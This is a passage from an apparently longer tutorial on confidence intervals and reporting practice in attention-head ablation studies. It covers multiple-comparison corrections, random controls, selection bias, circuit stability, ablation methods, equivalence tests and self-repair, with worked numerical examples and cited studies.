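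Researchers can do better by flipping signs for all heads together. They choose a random sign for each fact, multiply that fact's effects for all 144 heads by it, and record the largest absolute mean effect among the heads. A head's corrected p-value is the share of sign combinations for which this maximum is at least as large as the head's observed absolute mean effect. With ten facts, the smallest possible value is again 0.002, and it already accounts for the 144 comparisons. To get a small p-value, a head still needs a larger effect than the maximum that sign flips usually produce across all heads. Like the ordinary sign-flip test, this method assumes symmetric effects.

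| Approach with ten facts | Half-width for effects like the constructed ones | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One component, named in advance | 0.70 | Requires a prior reason to choose it |
| Five facts for selection, five for testing | 1.22 | Both steps are imprecise |
| Cross-fitting with five folds | About 0.70 | Describes the selection rule |
| Bonferroni correction for 144 heads | 1.73 | Misses all but very large or consistent effects |

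Corrections can also help a paper's claim. Niwa and colleagues tested whether the contributions of two pathways add up, using one test for each of four models and therefore a threshold of 0.0125. The p-value for Llama was 0.049, so the correction made a significant departure from additivity non-significant. The researchers favoured additivity, and a stricter threshold makes a hypothesis of no difference easier to keep. The size of the departure is more informative. It was at most 5% of the combined effect in three models, including Llama, and 7% in the fourth.

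The number of comparisons should include everything the researchers tried and could have reported. If they tested 144 heads with two ablation methods and two measures, there were 576 candidates for the largest effect.

### Comparison with random components

An interval that excludes zero indicates that ablation weakens the behaviour on average, but not that the component is special. Disabling almost any part of a model can disrupt it a little, so with enough prompts, nearly every head would have a detectable effect. Random controls test whether ablating this component does more damage than ablating others of the same kind.

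Huang compared the five selected heads with 1,000 random sets of five. Ablating the random heads lowered the log-probability by 0.029 on average, and ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.051. Ablating the selected heads lowered it by 0.412, more than any random set. To test whether the damage was specific to copying words, Huang also ablated the selected heads on simple addition. The effect on copying was only 0.139 larger than the effect on addition, so about two thirds of the damage also occurred on an unrelated task. A difference at least this large was fairly common among random sets (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The effect of the selected heads was therefore distinguishable from zero and from the effect of random heads, but the evidence that they specialise in copying is weak.

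To compare a component with controls, researchers can compute for each fact

(effect of the component) − (average effect of the random sets)

and bootstrap these paired differences.

The resulting interval still treats the random sets as fixed. In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) steered audio language models by changing the attention of 100 heads, and compared the selected heads with random ones from the same layers. In one model, five random draws gave accuracies from 0.008 to 0.650, while in another the accuracies differed by at most 0.025. A comparison with a single draw could therefore get even the direction of the difference wrong. Resampling the test items does not capture this variation, so Das gives no bootstrap interval for differences from random controls.

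Averaging over more random sets reduces the problem. If the sets' true effects have a standard deviation of τ, the average of R sets adds τ²/R to the variance of the difference. The range in Das's most variable model suggests a τ of very roughly 0.3, so 20 sets would still contribute a standard error of about 0.06. That would be precise enough for a gap like the one Niwa and colleagues found.

Researchers can also rank the selected component among the random sets. If k of R random sets do at least as well, the p-value is (k + 1)/(R + 1). It can't fall below 1/(R + 1), however many prompts there are. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, used 20 random sets in each of 12 settings, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048. The study applied Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided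 by the number of tests and, only if it passes, compares the others with gradually looser thresholds. No result could have passed, because the first threshold was 0.05/12, or 0.0042. The study therefore retested two of the settings with 250 sets, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.0040.

The controls also have to match the selected component in any property, such as its layer, that the comparison is meant to rule out as an explanation for the effect. Matching can become impossible when the selected set is large. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which studies the reasoning steps of language models, drew random controls from the same layers as its selected heads. When it ablated 512 heads, the selected set included more than half of the heads in some late layers. This left too few for a random draw, so the study used the lowest-scoring heads as controls instead. Niwa and colleagues avoided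 this problem by selecting at most half of the heads in any layer.

### Keeping only correctly answered facts

Many studies drop facts that the model gets wrong without ablation, because researchers can't study how a model recalls a fact it doesn't know. This filter changes the population that the interval describes. Niwa and colleagues kept only groups in which the answer changes over time and the model gives at least two different answers correctly. They also chose the four models that did best on the dataset. Their results are therefore about changing facts that capable models of this size can keep track of.

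The filter can also create an effect that doesn't exist in the unfiltered population. The clean logit difference is the ablated one plus the component's effect d, so keeping facts with a high clean score favours those on which d happens to be large. Suppose that over all facts d averages zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that the ablated score does too. If both are normally distributed and independent, half of the facts have a positive clean score. The average effect on that half is

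(1/√2) × √(2/π) = 0.56 logits,

although the component hurts as often as it helps. If the model answers 90% of the facts correctly, the same calculation gives a bias of only 0.14, because the filter removes few facts.

Held-out prompts don't remove this bias, since they normally pass through the same filter. Random controls help because the filter also raises their apparent effects, so a difference from the controls is less biased than a difference from zero. Another option is to use one wording to select facts the model answers correctly and a different wording to measure the ablation effect. This removes the bias from wordings that happen to produce the right answer. If some facts depend more on the component, the model will still answer more of those correctly, and the result still applies only to facts that pass the filter.

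Other filters change the population of prompts in different ways. *Thought Anchors* kept 32 mathematics problems that the model solved between 10% and 90% of the time. This avoids floor and ceiling effects but favours borderline problems, whose answers change more easily.

The bootstrap has to repeat any selection rule that depends on the whole sample, such as keeping the 20 facts with the highest clean scores out of 50. A filter that judges each fact separately can be applied once, before resampling, because a fact that passes will pass in every resample.

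### How much the selected components vary

Méloux and colleagues measured how strongly the selection of circuits depends on the prompts. A circuit is a set of connections between components that together carry out a task. A typical search for one scores every connection on each prompt, averages the scores and keeps the connections that matter most. The researchers drew 100 bootstrap datasets and repeated the entire search on each, for three language tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama).

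The study compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The index averaged 0.561 for bootstrap datasets, which corresponds to about 72% shared connections if the two circuits are equally large. It was 0.790 for entirely new datasets from the same source and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, or about 88% to 89% shared connections.

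The bootstrap gave the least stable circuits, which is surprising because a simple average should vary about as much between two bootstrap samples as between two new datasets of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than the individual connections are to sampling noise. But the circuits also disagreed with the full model at very different rates (44% for the bootstrap, 30% for new datasets and 15% for paraphrases), so the conditions may have differed in more than the sampling. The 0.561 figure is therefore good evidence of instability but a doubtful measure of how much a circuit would change with new prompts.

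They recommend reporting the average overlap from at least 100 resamples and tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, though their own bootstrap average is far below that.

Some of the instability comes from the scoring. Measuring exact effects takes too many runs for most circuit searches, so they usually estimate the effects from gradients. Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of these estimates across prompts was often larger than their mean. Relative to the mean, the estimates varied about twice as much as the exact effects. Wu and colleagues developed a method that weights each gradient by how far the activation moves at that point. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and searched for a circuit with each sample. The new method's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as the standard method's,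 so better scoring can reduce this "resampling variance".

Wu and colleagues are less optimistic about "rephrasing variance". When they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt in a subject-verb agreement task, the templates formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups. Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.799 for paraphrases, and the difference is probably because they averaged scores over whole datasets before choosing a circuit. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one complete circuit for a task, because a task can take countless forms. In an ablation study, a component chosen with one template may therefore have little effect in another, which is a stronger reason to sample templates than precision alone.

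The third kind, "sample-wise variance", is the variation between prompts that Wu and colleagues consider largely benign because of near-zero baselines. In one of their supporting examples, a circuit of 31 connections had a relative error of 0.27 on a single prompt, but the error rose to about 80 when they added more connections. Including more of the model is unlikely to make a circuit that much worse, so the jump reflects the ratio more than the circuit. This argument applies to relative errors on single prompts. Variation in the effects themselves still matters because it leads different samples to different components.

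Selection can also be very stable. When Huang ranked all 144 heads on each half of the data, the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.974. In one of Das's models, a ranking on separate recordings recovered 94 of the top 100 heads. Both studies ranked whole heads, which are far fewer than the connections between them, and Huang's prompts all had the same simple form. Huang used 100 prompts in each half and Das selected heads on 50 recordings, so neither result suggests that ten prompts would be enough. Das also stresses that a repeatable ranking shows only that the measurement is precise. The same heads can rank highest on an attention score every time even if they don't cause the behaviour.

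### Why ablation methods have different target quantities

Choosing between zero, mean and other kinds of ablation is a different sort of problem, because each method measures the effect of a different replacement. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over a reference set of prompts and the current prompt's deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

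Zero ablation and mean ablation can give very different effects for the same head. Suppose the right answer is always "is" and the wrong one always "are", and a head directly adds between 0.5 and 1.1 to the logit difference, depending on the prompt, with an average of 0.8. Zero ablation removes this contribution, so its average effect is 0.8. Mean ablation replaces each contribution with 0.8, so its average effect is zero. Increasing the number of prompts from ten to 10,000 makes both methods' confidence intervals much narrower but leaves their centers about 0.8 apart.

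*Optimal ablation for interpretability* explains such differences by separating two kinds of damage. Replacing a component's output deletes the information it carried about the prompt, and researchers usually want to measure the effect of this deletion. The replacement may also insert misleading information, which the paper calls spoofing. For example, an output from another prompt can make later layers respond to that prompt instead.

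To minimize spoofing, the paper proposes optimal ablation, which replaces the output with the constant a* that does the least damage on average. Damage is how far the ablated model's predictions move from the original model's, and g(a) is the average damage from a constant a. Zero and mean ablation each use some constant, so their average damage is at least g(a*). Resample ablation uses a random replacement. If it draws the other prompt independently, its average damage is an average of values of g(a), which can't be smaller than g(a*). Optimal ablation therefore never does more damage on average than the other three.

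In practice, optimal ablation does much less damage than the other methods. On the two-name sentences that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small, it did 11% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. The methods also rank components differently. The rank correlation with ablation that uses replacements from matched prompts with different names was 0.91 for optimal ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation. A component that looks important under one method may therefore not be worth selecting under another.

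Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with a constant fitted to data. If researchers fit the constant on the test prompts, it will suit those prompts unusually well, and the component will look less important than it is. In a factual recall experiment, the optimal ablation paper fitted the constant on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the other 40%. Such a split is hardly feasible with ten facts, because even the constant for a single head in GPT-2 small has 64 values to fit. Mean ablation has a milder version of the problem if the average comes from the ten test prompts. Researchers can avoid this by computing the average on a large, separate reference set.

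Other technical choices can matter as much. Méloux and colleagues changed how a circuit search combined scores across prompts and how it replaced activations, and the overlap with their reference circuit fell to 0.086 on one task. The two circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared 3, so their difference in size explains part of the low figure. Huang found a more basic problem in existing code, which zeroed part of an attention layer's output after the model had already mixed its heads together and so did not disable any individual head. The code's 144 effects had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists had no head in common.

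A bootstrap on the incorrect effects could have given narrow intervals, because the same error occurs on every prompt. Researchers also can't resample ablation methods as they resample facts, because zero, mean and optimal ablation are not random draws from a population of methods. They can choose the method that fits their claim before seeing the effects and compute a separate interval for each alternative. If they instead try several methods and report only the largest effect, they are selecting on the results, as with the 144 heads. Zero ablation will often give the largest effect, partly because it does the most spoofing.

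## Reporting the result and judging a published interval

A report has to state which unit the researchers resampled, how they found the component and which prompts they dropped. Readers can't work these out from an interval such as [0.52, 1.65], and these choices often matter more than the formula for the interval.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) helps with the first item, the target quantity. It treats a claim about a component's effect as an average over a population of intervention tests, each of which combines a prompt and its counterpart with a set of components. If the components are fixed in advance, only the prompts vary. If the evaluation samples many candidates, the rule for choosing them is part of the average's definition. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out that the result also depends on the replacement value,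 the metric and the reference distribution, which papers often leave implicit.

### What to state, and why

| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Target quantity: the measure, the ablation method and the population of facts | Zero and mean ablation can give different effects for the same head |
| Resampling unit and number of units | Fifty prompts about ten facts may be worth only 15 independent ones |
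| Type and level of interval | Seven 95% intervals for the constructed data have upper ends from 1.48 to 2.7 |
| Number of resamples | It shows how much the endpoints would move if someone reran the program |
| What the bootstrap held fixed, such as the model, templates and replacement outputs | The interval leaves out any variation in these |
| How the researchers chose the prompts and the component | Selection on the same data exaggerates the effect |
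| Excluded prompts and discarded resamples, with counts | Both change what the interval describes |
| The effect for every fact, in a plot or table | Readers can see outliers and compute any other interval themselves |

Conferences already ask for some of this. The checklist printed in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) tells authors to state which source of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars and what they assumed. They should also say whether a bar shows the standard deviation or the standard error. For the ten constructed facts, the standard deviation is 0.98 and the standard error is 0.31.

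The checklist recommends reporting a bar of two standard errors rather than a stated 96% interval when nobody has verified that the errors are normal. This avoids a false label, but readers still tend to take the bar for a 95% interval, even though with ten normally distributed effects the bar contains the true mean only 92% of the time. The guidelines on error bars also don't call for the number of independent units or how the authors selected the component, so a paper can follow all of them and still report a misleading interval.

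### A poor and a good report of the ten facts

A poor report of the constructed result might read:

> Ablating the head reduced the logit difference by 1.00 (95% bootstrap CI [0.52, 1.65]), showing that it is necessary for factual recall.

The numbers are correct, but a reader can't tell whether the head was the only one tested or the best of 144. The word "necessary" suggests that the model fails without the head, although only one answer changed. "Factual recall" is also much broader than ten prompts.

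A good report is longer. The details of the study in this one are as invented as the data:

> We tested one attention head, which we chose based on earlier work before running any ablations. We drew ten facts at random from a list of 2,000 landmark facts that the model answers correctly, and used the same template to ask about each one. We replaced the head's output with its average over 20,000 separate prompts. The mean logit difference between the right city and a wrong city chosen in advance fell from 2.50 to 1.50, an effect of 1.00 logits. The 95% Student's t interval is [0.30, 1.70]. A percentile bootstrap with 10,000 resamples of the facts gives [0.52, 1.65], which is probably too narrow for ten facts. The effects are skewed, and a bootstrap-t interval extends to 2.7, so the upper limit is uncertain. All ten effects were positive, but only one answer became wrong. Fact 10 had an effect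 of 3.5, and the mean without it is 0.72. We excluded no facts after the draw. The intervals apply to other facts from this list in this template, with the model, head and replacement output held fixed. The table gives all ten effects.

A paper that tests many components can state the shared details once and put the results in a table. The expanded percentile interval, [0.47, 1.82], could replace the t interval if the statistic had no standard error formula.

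The mean without fact 10 is a sensitivity check and shouldn't replace the main result. The t interval for the other nine facts is [0.36, 1.08], about half as wide as the original. It looks more precise only because the researchers removed a fact for having a large effect. They should check fact 10 for errors, such as a wrong answer token, and keep it in the main estimate if they find none. Readers can then compare the two means to see how much the result depends on fact 10.

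### Claims of no effect

Suppose the researchers ablate another head on ten facts and find a mean effect of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. The t interval is about [−0.62, 0.82], and the p-value is 0.76. This doesn't show that the head is unnecessary, because an effect of 0.8 logits, which would more than halve the odds of the right answer, is also compatible with the data.

To claim that an effect is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical practice, explains that they must choose and justify an equivalence margin, the smallest effect they would care about, before seeing the data. The test then checks whether the data rule out effects that large in both directions.

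The standard version uses two one-sided tests, one against each limit of the margin. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% because each test has its own 5% error rate and the true effect can't lie beyond both limits at once.

In an ablation study, the margin could be a tenth of the mean clean logit difference, or 0.25 logits for the constructed facts. The first row of the table below is the constructed component. The other rows show how the head with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 would look with different numbers of facts.

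| Result | 90% t interval | Conclusion with a margin of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 1.0, 10 facts | [0.43, 1.57] | The average effect is large enough to matter |
| Mean 0.1, 10 facts | [−0.48, 0.68] | Inconclusive |
| Mean 0.1, 200 facts | [−0.02, 0.22] | Negligible |
| Mean 0.1, 1,000 facts | [0.05, 0.15] | Different from zero, but negligible |

The first row passes what *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* calls a minimum-effect test, which checks whether an effect exceeds the margin. Passing it is a stronger result than an interval that excludes zero.

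Ten facts are rarely enough to show that an effect is negligible. With a standard deviation of 1, even an observed mean of zero would give a 90% interval from −0.58 to 0.58. To have an 80% chance of passing the test with a margin of 0.25, a study needs about 140 facts if the true effect is zero and about 275 if it is 0.1.

The test can work with ten units if they vary little. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) used it on ten language models to compare two kinds of probe (small models trained to read information from another model's activations). It applied a t test to the ten paired differences with a margin of 0.03, which can succeed only if the differences have a standard deviation below about 0.05. The study set the margin at twice an empirical tolerance for differences between layers. This rule is clear, but it bases the margin on variation in the measurements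 and doesn't justify treating a difference of 0.03 as too small to matter.

Researchers who did not set a margin in advance can report the smallest margin their data would pass. For the head on ten facts, that margin is 0.68 logits. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, reports such a margin using a standard error from a clustered bootstrap. The study has more than 11,000 paired trials, so even an effect far too small to matter would differ significantly from chance. The bound shows how large the effect could still be.

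Such a bound doesn't establish equivalence, because the researchers didn't decide beforehand that effects below it would be negligible. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, therefore calls its bounds "exclusion bounds". It classes one replication as inconclusive because the bound, 0.427, was too wide for a null result. It also notes that effects below a bound can accumulate over repeated use. Similarly, ablating several heads together may have a large effect even when ablating each one alone has a negligible effect.

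### Self-repair

A component can pass an equivalence test and still be important in the intact model, because later layers may compensate when researchers ablate it. This is called self-repair, and the backup heads described earlier are one example. The total effect that ablation measures is then smaller than the direct effect, which is what the component itself adds to the answer's score.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) measured this in the language model Chinchilla 7B by ablating whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts. Other attention layers increased their contribution, and late MLP layers that normally push down the model's top answer did so less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a weak ablation effect as evidence that a component is unimportant, and say that more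 important components are more likely to be robust to ablation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same phenomenon for single attention heads on ordinary text. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, so self-repair accounts for 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens and was sometimes larger than the head's own contribution. In those cases, the model did better without the head. A bootstrap over prompts includes this variation but can't correct for the average amount of repair, which lowers the estimate.

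Three "name mover" heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are an extreme case. They write the correct name to the output, but *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. If an effect had to exceed a tenth of the original value, 0.26, to count as important, these heads would barely qualify. Ablating the name movers and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

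Gong and colleagues use this interaction to find backups. They measure each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the three name movers already ablated, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. The ranking's score fell to about 0.40 when they first ablated other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method depends on ablating the right heads first.

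Researchers disagree about how self-repair works. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are active all along. In their account, a "counterweight" opposes a signal in proportion to its strength, and ablating the signal's source removes that opposition. They varied the signal in four models that judged statements true or false. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths well. Of 81 later components, 52 behaved as counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. This is good evidence that some components steadily oppose the signal in that task, but the researchers chose the components for their links to words about truth, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

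Their account also implies that zero, mean and resample ablation remove different amounts of the signal on different prompts. Part of the spread in a table of effects may therefore come from differences in how strong the intervention was rather than in how much the model relies on the component.

On either account, a small ablation effect is the loss that remains after compensation, and a report should describe it that way. A claim that the component does little in the intact model needs further evidence, such as a small direct effect or a small effect when researchers also ablate likely backups.

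### A published interval read closely

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* is unusually explicit about what its intervals cover. Li and colleagues gave Pythia-410M, a small open model, 200-symbol sequences containing either 50 or 150 Bs, with Cs in the remaining places. They measured how much the count changed the model's preference between two answer words, then searched for the attention heads responsible. The search added heads one at a time, choosing those that best combined removing the count effect when ablated with recovering it when patched. They compared the result with a simpler ranking of heads by direct contribution.

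With eight heads, Li and colleagues' search scored higher than the simpler ranking by 0.006, 0.030, 0.031 and 0.039 for the four ways of ordering the symbols. Only the last difference, for random order, has an interval (0.015 to 0.065), because the other orderings each produce a single distinct pair of prompts. Li and colleagues print a dash in place of the missing intervals and explain that it "does not denote zero uncertainty". This avoids false precision but leaves open how much the other three differences would change with different prompts. They also tested the selected heads with two changes of wording. Ablation still removed between 64% and 93% of the count effect, but this is only the range over eight tested conditions.

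Li and colleagues also state that their intervals are conditional on the selected heads and the replacement outputs. They selected heads on one batch of prompts and evaluated them on another, so selection doesn't inflate the estimate. But the interval doesn't account for the chance that another selection batch would have led to different heads. In an earlier version of the experiment, three searches on random-order prompts gave sets with a Jaccard overlap as low as 5/9, the overlap between two sets of seven heads that share five. The interval from 0.015 to 0.065 therefore applies to a comparison of two particular sets of heads and doesn't show how reliably one search method beats the other.

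In a separate test, Li and colleagues randomly swapped the high-count and low-count labels within pairs and reran the whole search 99 times. No rerun matched the original result, which gives p = 0.01, the lowest value possible with 99 reruns. This is good evidence that the search finds more than chance patterns, but it doesn't measure how much the effect would vary between searches.

They calculate their scores by dividing by the count effect, and the bootstrap keeps only resamples in which that effect is at least 0.01. This prevents division by a number close to zero but leaves out some uncertainty about the baseline. The rule probably made no difference to the random-order interval, because the count effect there was about 3.2. They also report an unnormalised result of 2.69 (interval 2.55 to 2.80), which doesn't need the rule.

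The problem is more serious in their test of whether the selected heads also matter for written reports. They divide the effect of heads chosen on symbols by the effect of heads chosen on reports, after subtracting the effect of random heads from both. They calculate this ratio only when its denominator is large enough, and omit the interval if more than 5% of resamples fail the same checks. For GPT-2, 9 of 12 conditions had a usable ratio, and 3 of those 9 had no interval. The average of 0.438 includes those three unstable ratios but excludes the three conditions with no usable ratio. The paper gives these counts, so readers can see that the average covers only the conditions where transfer could be measured.

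Li and colleagues don't claim simultaneous coverage, meaning that all their intervals contain their true values at once. They compare the search with four alternatives at five set sizes, which makes 20 comparisons for random order alone. If 20 intervals were independent and each had 95% coverage, all 20 would be correct in only 36% of studies. The real figure is higher because the comparisons share prompts and heads. A rough Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons would widen the interval for the 0.039 difference to about 0.00 to 0.08, so the advantage would be barely distinguishable from zero.

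The largest gap is that the result in the abstract has no interval for the choice of prompts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own criterion required one. Ablating eight heads chosen on symbols lowered accuracy on the written reports by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads. The difference is large enough to be plausible, but readers can't tell how much it would change with other reports.

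### Cut-offs for stability

Some guides replace this kind of reading with a single number. *F01 — Bootstrap Stability*, on the Mechanistic Validity website, divides the bootstrap standard error by the mean. In its table, a ratio below 0.03 is "highly stable" and one above 0.20 is "unreliable", with two grades in between. The accompanying text puts the limit for "highly stable" at 0.05 instead, and the page gives no derivation for either value.

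For the ten constructed facts the ratio is 0.295, which is above the limit of 0.20, so the result would be "unreliable" and "dominated by sampling noise". Yet all ten effects are positive and the t interval excludes zero. The ratio is roughly the reciprocal of the t statistic, so meeting the limit requires a t of about 5. With ten facts, a result is significant at the 5% level when t exceeds 2.26, which corresponds to a ratio below 0.44.

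The ratio also depends on the number of facts, n, because the standard error shrinks as 1/√n while the mean stays about the same. The table shows how many facts would be needed for effects of different sizes.

| Effect | Ratio below 0.20 | Ratio below 0.10 | Ratio below 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation half the mean | 7 | 25 | 278 |
| Constructed component | 25 | 97 | 1,075 |
| Mean 0.1, standard deviation 1 | 2,500 | 10,000 | about 111,000 |

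The last row shows why the cut-offs don't work for small effects. With 1,000 facts, that head has a 90% interval of [0.05, 0.15], which is precise enough to call the effect negligible, but its ratio is 0.32. If the true effect is exactly zero, adding facts doesn't improve the ratio, because the observed mean shrinks as fast as its standard error.

The guide applies its cut-offs to faithfulness scores, which measure how much of a behaviour a circuit preserves and are usually far from zero. But the grade also depends on how researchers express the score. If a circuit preserves 90% of the behaviour with a standard error of 2.5 points, the ratio of standard error to score is 0.028, or "highly stable". The same result expressed as a loss of 10% has a ratio of 0.25, or "unreliable". An interval in the original units has the same width either way, and researchers can compare that width with the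 smallest effect that would matter.

### Questions for a reader

These questions are ordered roughly from the most damaging fault to the least. The order is a judgement, and a severe case of a later fault can matter more than a mild case of an earlier one.

1. Did the code disable the component that the paper names? If it didn't, nothing else in the result can be trusted. Huang argues that neither a positive nor a null result from ablating a single head certifies itself. Readers can look for released code and a check of the intervention.
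2. Did the researchers choose the component on the prompts that gave the interval? If so, the effect is probably exaggerated. A trustworthy estimate comes from a component named in advance, from separate facts or from cross-fitting.
3. How many independent units are there? If a paper gives only the number of prompts or answers, readers should look for paraphrases, shared templates and duplicates. Hundreds of rows may come from fewer than ten units.
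4. What would ablating a similar component do? Without matched random controls, an effect above zero may only reflect general disruption.
5. Does the claim go further than the measurement? Common examples are "necessary" when hardly any answers change, "no effect" without an equivalence margin, and "unimportant" without a check for self-repair.
6. Is the result a percentage with a weak baseline, or a rate of exactly 0% or 100%? The first can have an unstable interval, and the second has a bootstrap interval of zero width.
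7. Do one or two facts determine the mean? If the paper doesn't show the individual effects, a large gap between the mean and the median is a warning sign.
8. Is the interval a percentile interval from a small sample? With ten facts and roughly symmetric effects, it should be about a fifth wider. Skewed effects may need a much longer upper side.
9. How many resamples did the program draw? The difference between 1,000 and 10,000 matters only when a conclusion is borderline.
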